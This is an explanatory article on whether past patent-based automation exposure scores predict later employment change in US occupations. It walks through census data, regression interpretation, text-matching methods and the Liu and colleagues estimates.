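# Do past automation patents predict later employment change in the occupations they touched?

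## The question and the data that bear on it

New machines change how many people an occupation employs, and economists have long tried to measure by how much. One way is to use patents, which give inventors exclusive rights to their inventions in return for publishing descriptions of what they do. Researchers compare these descriptions with lists of the tasks in each occupation. An occupation's patent exposure is a score for how closely its tasks match the patents issued in a given period. Using census counts of the people in each occupation, researchers can then test whether employment later grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations than in the rest.

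The longest such study, by Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, covers the United States from 1850 to 2020 and scores occupations against patents of every kind. Other researchers first pick out automation patents, using a stated rule to decide which patents describe technology that does work people do. The rule differs from study to study.

The answer matters because people read exposure scores as forecasts. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University scored 702 occupations and put 47 percent of US jobs at high risk of automation within a decade or two. They wrote that they were judging what technology could do, not predicting employment. Others still used the scores to project job losses in countries from Finland to South Africa, according to *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019). That paper compared the scores with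 what happened to US occupations between 2013 and 2018. The scores added nothing to the forecast once Coelli and Borland had sorted occupations by an older method (routine or not, manual or cognitive). *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), by the think tank ITIF, checked the scores against employment changes through the end of 2021. Insurance underwriters, the occupation with the highest risk score, had grown by 16.4 percent, and recreational therapists, with the lowest, had shrunk by 8.9 percent.

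Scores for exposure to artificial intelligence are now also easy to read as employment forecasts. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes four exposure categories beside its employment projections, but warns in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* that a category "is not a forecast of employment growth or decline." Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, likewise call such scores "signals, not forecasts." Whether higher exposure predicts job losses or gains can depend on which language model scores the occupations, as it did in a test described in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*. Researchers can compare patents from the 1920s or the 1960s with decades of later employment outcomes, which are not yet available for AI scores.

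### What patents, censuses and task lists record

Liu and colleagues gathered the text of about 3.9 million US patents from 1836 to 1975 and 8.2 million since. This record is useful because it is long and consistent. Each patent includes a date, a technical class and a description of the invention, but not whether anyone built it, how many firms bought it or what they paid. A patented machine may never be installed in any factory. The record also leaves out unpatented methods, even though a firm can reorganize its work around one.

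A technology can also come into use long after it is patented. In the discussion printed with the paper, the economist John Haltiwanger pointed to the barcode, which was patented in 1952 but took several decades to transform retail work. Katharine Abraham added the example of factory electrification and noted that new technology often requires large investments before it changes anyone's job. Lawrence Schmidt, one of the paper's authors, agreed that patents are an imperfect measure, since many advances in AI are not patentable. Researchers also search company filings and earnings calls for signs of adoption, but these sources are imprecise too.

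The way researchers turn patents into scores leaves out two more things. Liu and colleagues use the share of a period's patents that resemble a task, which captures the direction of invention but not its pace. If inventors had patented twice as much of everything in a decade, the scores would be the same. The measure also misses inventions that hurt an occupation without resembling its work. William Kerr, a discussant of the paper, gave the example of coal miners, whose prospects depend heavily on solar panels and batteries. A solar cell patent has little in common with a miner's tasks.

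The employment data come from the census, which counts people by occupation every ten years. For 1850 to 1940, Liu and colleagues use records of the whole population, but no usable individual records survive for 1890, so the series jumps from 1880 to 1900. For 1950 to 1990 they use samples of 1 or 5 percent, and for 2010 and 2020 they pool five years of a smaller annual survey. A 1 percent sample includes few people from a small occupation, so some of that occupation's apparent growth or decline is sampling noise.

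Occupation codes are a bigger difficulty. Early censuses often gave factory workers a different code from the artisans who had made the same goods, and in 1910 the Census Bureau moved to a more standardized classification based on what workers did. Researchers translate the codes of each census into a common scheme, which loses detail. The codes also hide moves within an occupation. A clerk who leaves a failed video rental shop for a shoe shop is still a retail sales clerk, so the census count does not change. A growth rate requires a headcount at the start and end of the decade, so an occupation that a new technology creates is left out of the comparison for the decade in which it appears.

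The third ingredient is the task list. The US government first published its *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* in 1939 and now maintains a database called O\*NET. No official list exists for earlier decades, so Liu and colleagues had a language model write about fourteen tasks for each occupation in each census decade. Such lists don't show how much time a worker spends on each task. They also leave out trust, personal relationships and what Lund and colleagues call tacit knowledge, the skill that workers cannot fully put into words. A fixed list also misses changes in the job over time, the subject of Freeman and Ganguli's 2020 paper *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*. David Autor, who has done much of the research on tasks and technology, wrote in a passage quoted by Coelli and Borland that he is "at best only moderately comfortable" with the official databases.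 Researchers have to choose among a great many scales, and little constrains the choice.

### How to read an estimate

Most studies in this field fit an equation of roughly this form to hundreds or thousands of observations, each of them one occupation in one period:

ln(employment at the end ÷ employment at the start) = b × exposure + controls + error

The left side is growth measured in logarithms, which researchers usually multiply by 100 and report in log points. They also rescale exposure so that one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical occupation lies from the average. If scores follow a bell curve, an occupation one standard deviation above the average is more exposed than about 84 percent of occupations. The coefficient b is then the difference in growth associated with one standard deviation more exposure, among occupations with the same values of the controls.

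If b is −13 log points, employment ends up about 12 percent lower than it otherwise would have been, because e (the base of natural logarithms) raised to the power −0.13 is 0.878. Employment can still grow in this case, since an occupation that would have grown by 30 percent grows by about 14 percent instead (1.30 × 0.878 = 1.14). Log points and percentages are nearly equal for small changes, so authors often use them interchangeably, but they differ more for large changes, and −40 log points means 33 percent lower.

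Each coefficient has a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance from sample to sample. One of Liu and colleagues' ten-year estimates is −13.2, with a standard error of 1.92. The range within about two standard errors of that estimate is −17 to −9. Zero is far outside this range, so chance is a poor explanation for the link.

A clear link can still be a weak guide to any single occupation. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in growth that the equation accounts for. In that same regression, R² is 0.019 after removing each decade's average growth. Exposure therefore accounts for about 2 percent of the differences in growth between occupations, and the other 98 percent comes from everything else, including fashion, trade and coding errors in the census. The standard deviation of occupations' growth over a decade is about 75 percent, much larger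 than the 13-point effect. If growth follows a bell curve and two occupations differ only by one standard deviation in exposure, the more exposed one will grow more slowly about 55 times in 100. ITIF's check of the Frey and Osborne scores found a similarly weak link. The correlation between risk scores and job loss was 0.26, which when squared gives an R² of about 7 percent.

Groups of occupations are easier to predict than single occupations, because chance events affecting each occupation partly cancel out in an average. NBER's *Technological Advance and Labor Demand* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that exposure to technology explains about 35 percent of the gap in growth between the most and the least educated groups of occupations since 1910. That figure is much larger than 2 percent, but nobody could have produced it in advance, because Liu and colleagues fitted the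 equation to each decade's own employment data and included patenting in each industry as an additional input.

So a link can be statistically clear without forecasting well. Neither a small standard error nor a fairly high R² shows that the link is causal, because a confounder (something other than the patented technology that is related to exposure and also changes employment) can produce both on its own.

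### Same-period, cumulative and later-window estimates

Estimates can treat the time between patents and employment change in several ways, and they measure different things. A same-period estimate links patent exposure to employment change over the same years, such as patents of the 1920s to employment change from 1920 to 1930. A cumulative estimate links exposure in an early period to the total employment change from then to a later date, such as patents of the 1920s to change from 1920 to 1950. A later-window estimate uses the same early exposure but counts only the change within a later period of fixed length, such as the 1940s.

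An invented occupation shows how far these can differ. Suppose 100,000 people work as ledger copyists in 1920, and many patents of the 1920s match their tasks. A comparison occupation is one standard deviation less exposed but otherwise alike, and it employs 100,000 people throughout.

| Decade | Copyists' growth relative to the comparison, that decade alone (log points) | Relative growth since 1920 (log points) | Copyists at the end of the decade |
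|---|---|---|---|
| 1920s | −13 | −13 | 87,800 |
| 1930s | −8 | −21 | 81,100 |
| 1940s | −3 | −24 | 78,700 |
| 1950s | 0 | −24 | 78,700 |

If a regression across many occupations found this same pattern, its same-period estimate would be −13. Its cumulative estimate would grow to −21 and then level off at −24, while its later-window estimates would shrink from −8 to −3 and then to zero. The cumulative estimate would still be large in 1960, but only because of losses that were complete by 1950, so it would not be a sign of further decline.

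If the occupations and controls stay the same, subtracting an earlier cumulative estimate from the next one gives the later-window estimate for the years between them (−24 minus −21 is −3). Standard errors can't be subtracted this way, so a reader can calculate a later-window estimate from published cumulative ones, but not its precision. A technology that spread as slowly as the barcode might instead show no effect in its first decade and its largest effect in the third. If copyist employment recovered, the later-window estimate would turn positive and the cumulative one would move back toward zero.

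A forecast made in 1930 can be tested only against what happened after 1930, so the later-window estimate is the relevant one. Published summaries can obscure the difference between later-window and same-period estimates. NBER describes lower employment growth "over the next decade," but the underlying regressions compare patents issued between, say, 1850 and 1860 with employment change over those same years. An observer in 1850 could not have read those patents. Liu and colleagues also hold the ten years of exposure fixed and measure employment change over periods of up to fifty years, which yields cumulative estimates.

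### Relative change only

All three kinds of estimate compare occupations with one another. The equations include a separate term for each decade, which absorbs anything that affected all occupations at once, such as a depression or a baby boom. The estimates therefore also leave out any general rise in prosperity that technology itself brought about, which economists call the missing intercept problem.

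The copyists' 12 percent shortfall in the 1920s is relative to a comparison occupation, so it does not show whether total employment in the two occupations rose or fell. The number of copyists could have fallen from 100,000 to 87,800 while the comparison occupation stayed the same size, or it could have held at 100,000 while the comparison occupation grew to 113,900. The coefficient is −13 in both cases, but total employment falls in the first and rises in the second. Workers changing occupations can also widen the gap without anyone losing work. When a copyist becomes a typist and typists are in the comparison group, the number of copyists falls and the comparison group grows.

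In the discussion of the paper, Adrien Auclert suggested that the authors could estimate the total effect by adding assumptions about how many more people would work when wages rise. Dimitris Papanikolaou replied that such assumptions would be hard to pin down with evidence, and the paper covers only relative demand.

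## How patents are matched to occupations

A patent and an occupation's task list may share few words even when they concern the same activity, because the patent describes a device or process rather than the work people do. Researchers have to choose which patents to include, what text represents an occupation, and how similar two texts must be to count as a match. Their choices differ, so the same invention can count as automation in one study and as help for workers in another.

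### Pairs of verbs and nouns

Michael Webb, then an economist at Stanford University, produced one of the earliest of these scores, for robots, software and artificial intelligence. He reduced patent titles to pairs of a verb and its object. He got 8,000 pairs from 16,400 AI patents, according to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*. He then extracted the same kind of pairs from the task descriptions of occupations and looked for overlap.

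For example, a patent title such as "method for diagnosing disease" would give the pair "diagnose, disease," and a physician's task of diagnosing a patient's condition would give "diagnose, condition." Webb used WordNet, a database that arranges words from the specific to the general, to recognize related pairs. An occupation scores higher when its pairs appear more often in the patents.

Readers can easily check this method by looking up the pairs behind any score. But a pair leaves out the rest of the sentence, so it can't show whether a machine makes the whole diagnosis or supplies one reading to the physician who makes it. Webb also gave each occupation a single score for each technology, which doesn't change across decades.

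### Breakthrough patents and whole texts

Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement*, compared whole documents instead. They used only breakthrough patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones, which suggests that the idea was new and that other inventors took it up. They identified these patents with a method Papanikolaou had developed with Bryan Kelly and others, which combines novelty and later influence into one measure of importance and counts the top 10 percent as breakthroughs.

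Kogan and colleagues took descriptions of occupations' tasks from the 1991 edition of the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. They grouped its more than 13,000 entries into much broader occupations and combined all the task descriptions for each occupation into one document.

They then replaced every word with a word vector, a list of numbers that places words with related meanings close together. Patents and task lists often use different terms for the same thing, and vectors allow a match without any word in common. "Research" and "quantify" are not synonyms, for instance, but each is among the three nearest neighbors of the other in one such set of vectors. The vector of a whole document is a weighted average of its words:

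document vector = sum of (weight of each word × vector of that word)

A word gets a high weight if it is frequent in the document but rare in other documents, so "loom" counts for more than "device." The similarity of a patent and an occupation is the cosine of the angle between their two vectors:

similarity = (patent vector · occupation vector) ÷ (length of patent vector × length of occupation vector)

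The resulting score is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Patents have become longer and more technical over time, which changes the scores for reasons unrelated to work, so the authors subtracted each year's average. They then set the lowest 80 percent of the adjusted scores to zero and rescaled the rest to run from 0 to 1. An occupation's exposure in a given year is the sum of its scores for that year's breakthrough patents, divided by the US population.

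Unlike the share that Liu and colleagues use, the score is a sum, so it rises when inventors produce more breakthroughs. But it is a poor basis for a forecast because it depends on which patents resemble later ones, which an observer in 1925 could not have known. The task descriptions also come from the end of the period. Kogan and colleagues study employment as far back as 1910, so they compare some patents with descriptions of jobs as people did them many decades later.

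### Separate matches for automation and augmentation

A machine can take over part of a job, or it can improve what the job produces and bring in more customers. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues tried to tell these effects apart by comparing every US invention patent from 1920 to 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation.

To identify automation patents, they compared patents with descriptions of the tasks that workers perform. They took the task descriptions from the 1939 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* for 1940 to 1980 and from the 1977 edition for later years, and removed any job titles from the text. A patent that resembles a task may describe a machine that can do it. For example, a 1976 patent for an "automatic mail processing apparatus" matches mail and paper handlers.

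An augmentation patent is one that matches what an occupation produces or offers, and that the researchers expect to raise demand for the occupation's work. To find these patents, they compared patents with job titles from the Census Alphabetical Index, a reference book that census staff use to sort people's descriptions of their jobs into occupation codes. Each edition lists about 35,000 titles, which the researchers treat as descriptions of an occupation's output. For example, a 1999 patent for strengthening and repairing fingernails matches a group of personal appearance workers that includes the title "Technician, fingernail."

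The remaining steps are the same for both scores, so they differ only because of the text used to describe each occupation. The authors measured similarity with word vectors, kept the top 15 percent of matches in each decade and counted the matched patents for each occupation. They gave more weight to patents with many citations for their age. These weights, like breakthrough status, depend on what later inventors did.

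One patent can fall into both groups. "System and method for securing data" counts as augmentation for computer scientists and as automation for office machine operators. The two scores are also correlated across occupations, at 0.63 for 1940 to 1980 and 0.74 for 1980 to 2018, so they share about 40 percent of their variation in the earlier period and 55 percent in the later one. Autor and colleagues expected some overlap, since strong demand for an occupation's output gives inventors a reason to pursue both kinds of technology, but they allow that it may also reflect the limits of their method. To separate the two effects, they rely on occupations where the scores differ. Between 1940 and 1980, elevator operators and telegraph operators had much more exposure to automation than to augmentation, while the reverse was true of civil engineers.

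Some matches are also hard to interpret. The automation match links a 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat to laundry and dry cleaning workers. Such a coat might reduce demand for dry cleaning, but it doesn't automate a dry cleaner's work.

### Task lists for each decade

For scores that reach back to 1850, Liu and colleagues used language models to prepare the text on both sides of the comparison.

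The scanned text of old patents is often of poor quality, so a small version of Meta's Llama model summarized each patent by answering four questions: what the invention did, what was new about it, how producers could use it at the time, and which industries were most likely to use it. The model was instructed to avoid extrapolating too much. It failed to produce a usable summary for fewer than 0.5% of patents.

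To list the tasks in each occupation, they used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that can search the web. They asked it to act as an expert in economic history, describe an occupation's daily tasks in a given year in the style of the government's O\*NET database, and give its sources. They stressed that the answer must be specific to the period. Repeating this for each census occupation from 1850 to 2010 produced 84,393 entries, each a task in one occupation and one decade. The same model labeled about 45 percent of the entries manual, 34 percent cognitive and 21 percent interpersonal.

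The authors then used another OpenAI model to turn every patent summary and every task into a vector of 1,536 numbers, leaving the answer about industries out of the patent vectors. They calculated the cosine similarity of each patent with each task and subtracted the average for each year, because wording changes over the decades. A task counts as exposed to a patent if their adjusted similarity is above the 95th percentile of patent-task pairs.

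They set this cutoff separately for each decade's tasks, using patents from the twenty years on either side of the decade's start. For the tasks of 1940, they used patents from 1920 to 1959. Cutoffs at the 90th or 99th percentile gave nearly identical results. Because each decade has its own cutoff, it is hard to compare an occupation's exposure in 1980 with its exposure in 1920, so the scores are better suited to comparing occupations within a decade.

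The exposure of a task j is the share of the period's patents that match it:

E(j) = (1 ÷ N) × Σ 1[s(p, j) > c]

Here N is the number of patents in the period, s(p, j) is the demeaned similarity of patent p and task j, and c is the cutoff. The bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and Σ means adding up over all the patents. An occupation with J tasks has a mean exposure M and an exposure concentration C:

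M = (1 ÷ J) × Σ E(j)

C = (1 ÷ J) × Σ (E(j) − M)²

In these two lines the sum runs over the occupation's tasks. Concentration is the variance of exposure across tasks, so it is zero if all tasks are equally exposed. It is included because the paper's economic model implies that workers are better off if a technology affects only a few of their tasks. They can then spend more time on the tasks it doesn't affect, and their work becomes more productive.

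The answer about industries goes into a separate measure of how quickly patenting grows in each industry, a proxy for gains that can reach everyone who works there. This match is rougher than the one to occupations. For example, the summary of a patent for a raisin-harvesting machine listed agriculture as the likely user, but the method assigned the patent to the census industry "Agricultural Machinery and Tractors," which makes such machines rather than using them.

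### An example with four tasks and ten patents

Suppose the language model lists four tasks for the ledger copyists of 1920: copying entries, adding up columns, filing ledgers and answering clients' questions. If the patent office had granted only ten patents in the 1920s, there would be 40 pairs of a patent and a task to check.

One of the ten is a 1924 patent for an adding machine. Its similarity to the task of adding up columns is 0.46, and the average for all pairs with 1924 patents is 0.31, so its demeaned similarity is 0.15. If the cutoff is 0.12, the patent and the task match. A 1928 patent for a cash drawer has a slightly higher similarity to the same task, 0.47, but the 1928 average is 0.37, so its demeaned similarity is 0.10 and it doesn't match.

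Suppose the 40 checks match copying entries to four patents, adding up columns to three, filing ledgers to one and answering questions to none. The exposures of the four tasks are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, with a mean of 0.2. Their differences from the mean are 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. The squares of these differences add up to 0.10, and dividing by four gives a concentration of 0.025. The table compares the copyists with two other invented occupations that also have eight matches.

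| Occupation | Matches for each of its four tasks | Mean exposure | Exposure concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger copyists | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| Exposure spread evenly | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Exposure in one task | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

All three have the same mean exposure, but the last has three untouched tasks out of four. According to the economic model, employment should hold up best there. Real exposures are much lower, because only about 5 percent of pairs pass the cutoff.

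The formulas weight all tasks equally, although the economic model behind them weights tasks by their importance. Christina Patterson, a discussant of the paper, argued that this can mislead because the language model tends to produce ten to fifteen tasks for any job. It gave her twelve for a 1920s telephone operator, including plugging in cords, watching lights and ringing subscribers. She saw many of these as parts of one core task, connecting and managing calls. Automatic exchanges took over that core task, but the scores would treat them as affecting many tasks, so exposure would look less concentrated. Exposure would look concentrated mainly when a technology affected a peripheral task. Jobs with concentrated exposure might then do better because their core task was spared, even if no worker shifted time from one task to another.

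Lawrence Schmidt replied that splitting up a task can act as a weight, since important tasks would appear more often in the list. The last row of the table shows what would happen if the model had divided the exposed task into three. The occupation would have six tasks with 8, 8, 8, 0, 0 and 0 matches, and its mean exposure would rise from 0.20 to 0.40. This would make the measure more accurate if the task takes up half of the working day, but less accurate if it takes up a tenth. Papanikolaou added that he and his coauthors had found similar results in other research that used task weights from O\*NET, but no such weights exist for most of the period since 1850. Patterson suggested asking a language model to estimate them, but both authors doubted that current models are good enough at producing numbers.

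### What a match means

Some matches fit the historical record well. When a loom's warp (the threads that run lengthwise through the cloth) runs out, someone has to tie the ends of a new warp to the old one. The Barber-Colman warp-tying machine, patent 1,115,399, mechanized this work. The economist Harry Jerome wrote in 1934 that it replaced about fifteen hand operators and needed only one person to run it. Liu and colleagues find that the occupations closest to this patent include thread makers, lace makers, carpet makers and sewing machine operators. Kogan and colleagues, using different task descriptions and older software, also matched it to textile workers. Both methods matched the patent to the right trade, but not to the exact job the machine replaced.

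Patent 1,138,792, for a calculating machine, is just as clear a match for accountants and auditors, because its text is close to their task of preparing balance sheets and profit and loss statements from ledgers and journals. But an accountant who can add columns faster may serve more clients, and Liu and colleagues cite this patent as one that could plausibly complement workers. They say the same of a patent close to an airplane mechanic's task of diagnosing hydraulic failures. The text similarity is the same whether the machine replaces workers or makes them more useful.

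Other matches seem to rest only on shared vocabulary. Liu and colleagues link a patent for a cotton picker spindle to textile weavers, probably because descriptions of textile work also often mention cotton and spindles. But mechanical cotton pickers took over the jobs of farm laborers. Kogan and colleagues matched a 1922 patent for a metal vehicle wheel most closely to automotive mechanics, although a wheel doesn't replace mechanics.

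Relying on wording also gives some technologies more influence than others. Liu and colleagues sorted patents into twenty groups for each of three long periods. From 1920 to 1980, industrial chemistry, polymers and electronics accounted for many patents but little exposure, while machinery's share of exposure was far larger than its share of patents. A patent for a new polymer mostly describes a substance, so its text resembles few task descriptions, even if the polymer changes how a whole industry works. After 1980, software and networking were the largest source of exposure.

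### How each study identifies automation

A match alone doesn't show that a patented technology replaces workers, so researchers need another way to decide which patents are about automation. Different researchers make that decision at different stages of the method.

| Authors | Patents included | Description of the occupation | What counts as automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | Robots, software and AI | Tasks | Overlap with a technology chosen in advance |
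| Kogan and colleagues, 2021 | Breakthroughs | Tasks, from the 1991 dictionary | No separate rule |
| Autor and colleagues | All inventions, 1920–2018 | Tasks and, separately, job titles | A match with tasks |
| Kogan and coauthors, 2023 | Breakthroughs | Tasks, sorted into routine and non-routine | A match with routine tasks |
| Liu and colleagues | All | Tasks, listed anew for each decade | No rule; inferred from the employment results |

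In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label every task as routine or non-routine. They call a breakthrough patent labor-saving for an occupation if it resembles the occupation's routine tasks and labor-augmenting if it resembles the non-routine ones, because they assume machines replace people more easily in routine work. They report that the labels, added up by occupation, agree closely with an established index of routine work.

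Under this rule, "augmenting" has a different meaning than in *New Frontiers*. Autor and colleagues would treat the patent for diagnosing hydraulic failures as automation for airplane mechanics because it resembles a task they do. Kogan and colleagues would treat the same patent as labor-augmenting if GPT-4 labels diagnosis as non-routine. So two studies that both report that augmentation raises employment may be about different inventions.

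Other researchers, including Katja Mann and Lukas Püttmann, use a patent's text or technical categories to classify it as automation or not. They don't match each patent to the occupations whose tasks it resembles, so their results apply to broader groups, such as all workers in a region.

In their 2021 paper, Kogan and colleagues say their measure captures technology that displaces workers, citing historical examples and the lower employment and pay that followed in exposed occupations. Some of the examples are strong. The patent that best matches loan interviewers and clerks describes loan processing as "a labor-intensive business" and proposes a cheaper way to screen applications.

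Liu and colleagues match patents of every kind to occupations and infer the patents' effect from employment results. Because employment grew more slowly in occupations with higher mean exposure, they conclude that the matched technologies mostly replaced labor. This avoids having to judge millions of patents in advance, but it works only if exposure caused the slower growth. If employment in exposed occupations grew more slowly for some other reason, the estimate would be negative even if the patents had replaced no workers. The conclusion that the patents were labor-saving therefore can't also serve as evidence that they caused the slower growth. The same kind of match can also accompany opposite results, since exposure of cognitive tasks was associated with employment gains before the 1960s and losses afterward.

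### Checking the task lists

Liu and colleagues compared their generated task lists for 1940 with the official tasks in the 1939 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, those for 1980 with the 1977 edition, and those for 2010 with O\*NET. For each occupation, they averaged the vectors of the generated tasks and measured how close the result was to the average for the official tasks. As a baseline, they compared each generated list with the official tasks of a different occupation chosen at random. In all three periods, the generated lists were much closer to the official tasks of the right occupation than to those of the random one.

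This shows that the model can distinguish machinists from bakers, but it is a weak test of whether the model can distinguish a machinist of 1940 from one of 2010. A list of a modern machinist's tasks would probably also be closer to the 1939 entry for machinists than to the one for bakers. A harder test would be to check whether the 1939 entry is closer to the 1940 list than to the 2010 list for the same occupation. The 2010 lists were so close to O\*NET that the authors think the model found O\*NET in its web search, in which case the comparison is partly between O\*NET and itself. There is no official description to compare with for the decades before 1939.

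William Kerr worried that language models might "cast today's information backward" and create circular links. The models are trained on texts written long after the period in question, including accounts of which jobs disappeared and why. When asked about telephone operators in 1920, a model may emphasize plugging in cords because automatic exchanges made that work famous. Its list of tasks would then resemble the patents for those exchanges more closely than a list written in 1920 would. If this happened often, occupations that later declined would get higher scores because they declined, and part of the link with employment would come from the measure itself. The patent summaries could introduce the same problem, since the model that wrote them was also trained on texts about what became of the inventions. Hindsight unrelated to decline, such as adding modern duties to old jobs at random,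 would tend to weaken the link.

The sources the model listed give some reason for concern. Those for firefighters in 1940 included a report from the city of Dayton for that year, but also Wikipedia, a government jobs website and a job description from the city of Brentwood. The five tasks printed in the paper could appear in a job advertisement today, although that may only mean that the work has changed little. The sources for airplane mechanics in 1950 included a fourth edition of the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, "Revised 1949," but the fourth edition was not published until 1977.

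Kerr suggested asking other models or human readers whether a task list describes the work of, say, 1880, and which task looks most out of place. For later years, which have official descriptions, Katharine Abraham proposed telling the model to ignore them and seeing whether it still produces similar tasks. Papanikolaou agreed that checking the lists was important but said that the model does not always follow instructions and that it is hard to know which sources it uses. Schmidt pointed to the lists' agreement with the official records and said that those for several example occupations looked reasonable, but neither response settles whether the nineteenth-century lists are accurate.

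The paper repeats the work with two other language models, GPT-4o without the search feature and a large version of Llama. The table gives the resulting same-period estimates over ten years, in log points per standard deviation of mean exposure, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Model that wrote the task lists | 1850–1920 | 1910–1970 | 1960–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with web search | −6.3 (2.6) | −4.7 (2.0) | −11.4 (1.4) |
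| GPT-4o without search | −1.7 (3.4) | −1.0 (2.1) | −10.3 (1.4) |
| Llama | −1.6 (3.6) | −2.8 (2.2) | −10.3 (1.4) |

From 1960 on, the choice of model hardly affects the estimates. Before 1920, only the lists from the model with web search give an estimate clearly different from zero. Liu and colleagues describe the results for 1910 to 1970 as comparable across models, but how comparable they are depends on the equation. With mean exposure alone, as in the table, GPT-4o without web search and Llama give estimates that are hard to distinguish from zero. Adding exposure concentration to the equation gives estimates of −15.4 with web search, −14.7 for GPT-4o without it and −7.2 for Llama.

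Web search may make such a difference in the early decades for two reasons. It may turn up documents from the time, such as the federal study of wages and hours in the steel industry from 1907 to 1912 that the model listed for steelworkers in 1910. Better lists would then reveal a link that poorer ones obscure. But it may also turn up later histories of trades that machines destroyed, which would strengthen the link through hindsight. The employment estimates can't be used to separate these effects, because both would make the estimates more negative. Historians could separate them by comparing the lists with job descriptions from before 1920, such as trade manuals and apprenticeship records, without knowing which occupations had high scores.

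## Evidence from US censuses since 1850

Liu and colleagues compared each decade's exposure scores with employment growth in the same occupations. They based the comparison on a model of how firms divide work between people and machines, because an invention that takes over a task can either raise or lower the number of people firms need.

### The task model

The model is a simpler version of one that three of the paper's authors built with Menaka Hampole to study AI in firms. In it, each occupation consists of several tasks, and firms do each task with a mix of labor and machines made for that task. A new technology makes those machines cheaper for a given quality.

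When machines get cheaper, firms replace some labor with them, but the occupation's output also gets cheaper, so firms buy more of it. If a copying machine halves the cost of a ledger page, offices need fewer copyists per page but order more pages. The net effect on employment depends on elasticities of substitution, which measure how much buyers switch from one thing to another when relative prices change. With an elasticity of 2, a 1 percent fall in the price of machines relative to labor leads firms to use about 2 percent more machines relative to labor. Liu and colleagues' slides for the paper list four such elasticities.

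| Symbol | What buyers switch between |
|---|---|
| ν (nu) | Machines and labor within a task |
| ψ (psi) | Tasks within an occupation |
| χ (chi) | Occupations within an industry |
| θ (theta) | Industries within the economy |

From these the authors derive an approximate formula for the change in the logarithm of an occupation's employment, N:

Δ ln N ≈ ζ × η_m × M + (ζ ÷ 2β) × η_o² × C + industry effects + economy-wide effects

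M is the average fall in machine prices across the occupation's tasks, in logarithms, and C is the variance of those falls. Patents don't record prices, so the authors use mean exposure to stand for M and exposure concentration to stand for C. The symbol ζ measures how readily workers enter an occupation when its pay rises, and β measures how hard it is for them to shift time between tasks. The two remaining terms are

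η_m = −s (ν − χ) ÷ [ζ + νs + χ(1 − s)]

η_o = −sβ (ν − ψ) ÷ [1 − β + β(νs + ψ(1 − s))]

where s is the share of costs that goes to machines.

The sign of the mean effect depends on whether firms can replace labor with machines (ν) more easily than they can replace one occupation's output with another's (χ). If ν is larger, a technology that affects all of an occupation's tasks lowers employment in that occupation, as in the paper's example of automatic telephone switching. If χ is larger, the occupation's output becomes cheaper and demand for it grows enough to raise employment.

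The concentration effect can't be negative, because η_o is squared. Liu and colleagues give the example of a tool that files expense reports for academic economists, who can then spend the time on research. Workers move toward the tasks that now pay best, so a rise in the value of one task raises their earnings more than an equal fall in another lowers them. More people then want the job than if the same technology had affected every task equally.

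The size of these effects can be estimated with values the paper uses elsewhere, which are 4.63 for ν, 1.34 for χ, 0.5 for both ψ and β, 0.42 for ζ and 0.4 for s. If machine prices fall by one log unit, or 63 percent, for all of the copyists' tasks, then M is 1, C is 0, and the formula gives a fall in employment of about 18 log points. If prices instead fall by two log units for half the tasks and don't change for the other half, M is still 1 but C is also 1, and employment falls by only about 6 log points. The formula is less accurate for changes this large, but the comparison shows how much the effect on employment can depend on the spread of a technology across tasks.

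The theory allows the mean effect to be positive or negative, so only the data can determine its sign. The prediction that concentration has a positive effect is firmer, and the data can test it.

### Estimates for all occupations

Following the formula, the regression adds exposure concentration to the basic equation for employment growth:

ln(employment at the end ÷ employment at the start) = b × mean exposure + g × exposure concentration + controls + error

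Both the ten-year and twenty-year estimates compare patents with employment change over the same period, even though the paper sometimes calls the employment growth "subsequent." For example, the twenty-year estimates compare patents from 1920 to 1939 with employment change from 1920 to 1940. The table gives the estimates in log points per standard deviation, with standard errors in parentheses.

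| | Ten years | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Mean exposure, with concentration in the equation | −13.2 (1.92) | −21.2 (3.33) |
| Exposure concentration | 6.5 (1.91) | 8.9 (3.31) |
| Mean exposure, with concentration left out | −7.9 (1.17) | −13.9 (2.17) |
| Observations | 3,212 | 3,166 |

Among occupations with equally concentrated exposure, one standard deviation more mean exposure goes with employment about 12 percent lower after ten years and 19 percent lower after twenty. All of the estimates are more than two standard errors from zero, and most are much further away. When the authors give large occupations more weight, the mean-exposure estimates change little, to −11.1 and −21.8, so small occupations with noisy headcounts don't account for them. In the model's terms, a negative b means that ν is larger than χ. (In discussing the result, the authors compare ν with ψ, but their formula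 for the mean effect contains χ.)

The smaller estimates in the third row describe a typical exposed occupation better, because mean exposure and concentration usually rise together and few occupations are high on one and average on the other. The ten-year estimate shrinks from −13.2 to −7.9 when concentration is left out, and the difference of 5.3 is about 0.8 times the concentration estimate of 6.5. An occupation one standard deviation more exposed therefore tends to have exposure about 0.8 standard deviations more concentrated, and the gain from concentration offsets roughly 40 percent of the loss from exposure. The paper puts the estimate without concentration at 6–7 points, while its appendix gives −7.9, −8.0 and −5.8, depending on the controls.

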